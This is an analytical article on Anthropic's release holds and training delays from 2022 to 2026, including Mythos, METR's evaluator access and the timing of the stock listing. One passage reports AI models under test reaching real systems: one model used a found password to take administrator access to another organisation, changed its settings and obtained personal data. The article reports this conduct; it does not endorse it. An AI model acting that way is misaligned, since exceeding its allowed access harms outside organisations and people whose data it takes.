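Anthropic has held back or delayed something at least six times since 2022. Usually it kept a finished model from the public and went on working with it internally. As far as outsiders know, it has postponed the start of a frontier training run only once, and that delay is the hardest to check.

### Two early releases

In the summer of 2022 Amodei decided not to release the first Claude, which Anthropic had just finished training. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he didn't want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic kept testing the model internally. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei told TIME he suspected the decision had been right, but that "it's not totally clear-cut".

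TIME says the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. That is a guess, since nobody knows whether Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did. But Anthropic was then a startup of roughly 50 people, and it gave up the chance to launch first. Even if releasing Claude would have started the race, holding it back delayed the race by only about three months.

The second case was much smaller. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that rivals were also rushing to release new models and that Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model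 was weaker than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful". A worse result could have delayed the release much longer, because the Responsible Scaling Policy then required Anthropic to weaken or postpone a model whose safeguards weren't ready.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In an October post on X quoted by the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company also dropped its general promise to pause that February. It announced the model in April but restricted access, saying it was too dangerous for the public. Its main worry was the damage the model could do to computer security. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

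Holding back Mythos Preview hurt Anthropic's sales more than its research. Staff could still use the model, and the company tested its research judgement that April. Anthropic also kept selling other models, including Opus 4.7, which was out by May. The lost sales may still have been large. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so four months without its best model on general sale is a long time. The loss depends on how much more customers would have paid for Mythos than for what they bought instead.

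Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic announced the model in April and released it more widely in June, but they have to rely on Anthropic's claim that it could have released the model in February.

In his November essay, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission, and linked to a post on X, apparently the one about Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

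### The halts of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In October the company gave more detail about such incidents in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that four models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because an outside testing partner had mistakenly left internet access on.

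In one incident, an early version of a model was working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings there and obtained someone's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had responded to the incidents by halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for several weeks. This was a sensible response because it stopped the kind of test that had gone wrong and the training most likely to cause something similar.

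Anthropic kept working on more capable models through the summer, though, so this wasn't a pause in frontier development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR later found that Anthropic had finished training one unreleased model in July, a second in August or September and a third in September or October.

### The hold on new models in autumn 2026

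By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one of them, according to a Reuters report on Global News. Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves the classifiers that catch misuse. The internal delay is more unusual because it limits Anthropic's own staff's use of a model that they might otherwise use to build the next one.

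Neither measure has a published end date, and it isn't clear which models they cover. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold on releases either began after that or didn't apply to them. The three models METR described were unreleased when it published its findings on 5 November, but Anthropic may have released one or more of them four days later under a product name. Until Anthropic names the models it is holding back, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept to the hold.

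### One training delay, disclosed twice

Anthropic told investors in its S-1 prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had decided to delay pretraining a new base model by over a month to protect the model's weights from theft, Tech Trenches reports. When Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, it was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was meant to improve the model's alignment as well as secure its weights, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

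These are almost certainly the same delay. Hindustan Times wrote in October as if the pause had already happened, but if the run was due to start in November, Anthropic must have been describing a plan.

The delay could be much longer than six weeks. If the run starts on 1 January after a delay of exactly six weeks, it was originally planned for 20 November. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November and instead starts on 31 January, the delay is 13 weeks.

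Anthropic described the delay very differently in the prospectus and the essay. In the prospectus, Anthropic included it in about 94 pages of risk factors and warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. The essay described it as a way to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety". Both descriptions can be accurate, since a delay can be responsible and still hurt the business.

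The two documents are harder to reconcile on whether Anthropic would slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest of pacing must be industry-wide. Five weeks later Amodei announced the 14-day wait, which Anthropic adopted without its rivals. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have been more cautious when writing for investors.

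Amodei says the delay let Anthropic move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number means little unless we know how serious the issues were. If even a few would have let a thief reach the model weights, Anthropic had a strong reason to wait.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. METR's findings give that some support. If Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, it makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in 12 weeks then. METR's range for the speedup, from 1.3 to 3 times, gives about 8 to 18 weeks. These figures are upper limits, because Anthropic postponed only one run and continued other research.

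The table compares the delays of 2026 with what Anthropic trained or released at about the same time.

| Period | What Anthropic held back | What it trained or released |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | General release of Mythos | Opus 4.7, by May |
| Several weeks in summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Internal models finished in July and in August or September; Opus 5.5 released on 22 September |
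| Autumn, no end date | General release of new frontier models and full internal use of one | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November |
| November to January | Pretraining of the next model | The same two models |

Tech Trenches points out that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. But Anthropic had pretrained the models it released in November well before then, so their timely release is little evidence of what the pretraining delay will cost. Any lost sales will come in 2027, when the postponed model would otherwise have been ready.

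### What could METR see?

METR has had two separate, easily confused arrangements with Anthropic in 2026. The first, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, was a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones, according to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

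The second arrangement is the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what was removed. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so Anthropic seems to have made concessions.

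The November findings came from the first arrangement, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

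This is the best evidence on whether the earlier holds slowed Anthropic down. Its models made about two years' worth of progress, at the previous rate, in a year when it kept Mythos from general release for four months and paused some training for several weeks. Progress might have been faster without those measures, but they didn't stop it from accelerating. METR's study ended too early to measure the effect of the pretraining delay.

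METR also showed that outsiders with access can correct the company. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic considered it plausible that the speedup exceeded two (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the figures in that version. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

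In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

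Cotra seems to mean the doubling in the speed of progress that is part of the policy's definition of a "highly capable" model. If she is right, one of the conditions for a mandatory delay has been met. But the policy's lead clause applies only if Anthropic also has a significant lead, and it hardly had one in November. Amodei described the pretraining delay as proactive, and nothing suggests that the policy required it.

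The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, though the redactions also suit Anthropic's interest in staying ahead of those developers.

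The November assessment can't confirm the pretraining delay, because METR's access for that study ended before the run was due to start. But METR may know more about the original plan than the blog Tech Trenches assumes when it claims that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date. METR's staff were looking at pretraining data and forecasts for future models until the end of October.

The embedded evaluators are better placed to check whether a frontier pretraining run begins before January, and Anthropic couldn't veto a finding about its own practices. Anthropic might object that the details are confidential, since its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names compute and training information as commercially sensitive. But METR has already published the months in which three unreleased models finished training. Adding that no such run had started would disclose no confidential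 information that Amodei hadn't already announced. METR doesn't appear to have published such a statement.

Even METR would find it hard to establish why Anthropic waited. A company might postpone a run because its data or chips weren't ready and then describe the delay as a safety measure. Internal messages from October would be better evidence than the run's start date, if the evaluators could read them and publish what they found.

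### Did the delay suit the stock market listing?

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case that it did. Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a risk before the listing, and eleven days after it Amodei presented the same delay as leadership on safety. The blog also finds that, over the year, Anthropic's warnings repeatedly came close to a product launch or a financing event, though the writer admits having no proof that anyone planned this. The pattern is weak evidence, because Anthropic released models and raised money so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have come close to one or the other.

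The order of events also counts against the charge, because Anthropic had already raised its $81 billion when the essay appeared. If the company had wanted the delay to help sell shares, it would have publicised the delay before raising the money, but it listed it among the risk factors. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus, which is the opposite of using safety to attract investors.

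The essay could still have helped the share price, and the co-founders hold a great deal of stock. The shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, and on the day of the essay they rose 15.9% to $106.45, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that investors saw no cost in a six-week delay, but also notes that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy. Anyone who had read the prospectus had also known about a delay for five weeks, so the rise is very weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

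The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why even the writer at Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. Anthropic had committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. It has to pay this whether or not it is training a new model, although it can use some of the chips to serve customers in the meantime.

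Nobody has published a figure for what the delays cost. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz blames a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. The slowdown also came before the pretraining delay.

The purpose Anthropic gave in the prospectus is a better reason for doubt than the timing of the essay. A company would want to protect its weights from thieves even if it cared nothing about safety, because the weights are its most valuable property. Better security also reduces the danger to everyone else, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards. But the commercial motive makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice than the hold on Mythos, a product that customers wanted.

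If Amodei extends the delay in January to finish the alignment work, the extension would be more convincing than the first six weeks, because it would do little to protect Anthropic's property and would come when shareholders expect the run to begin.
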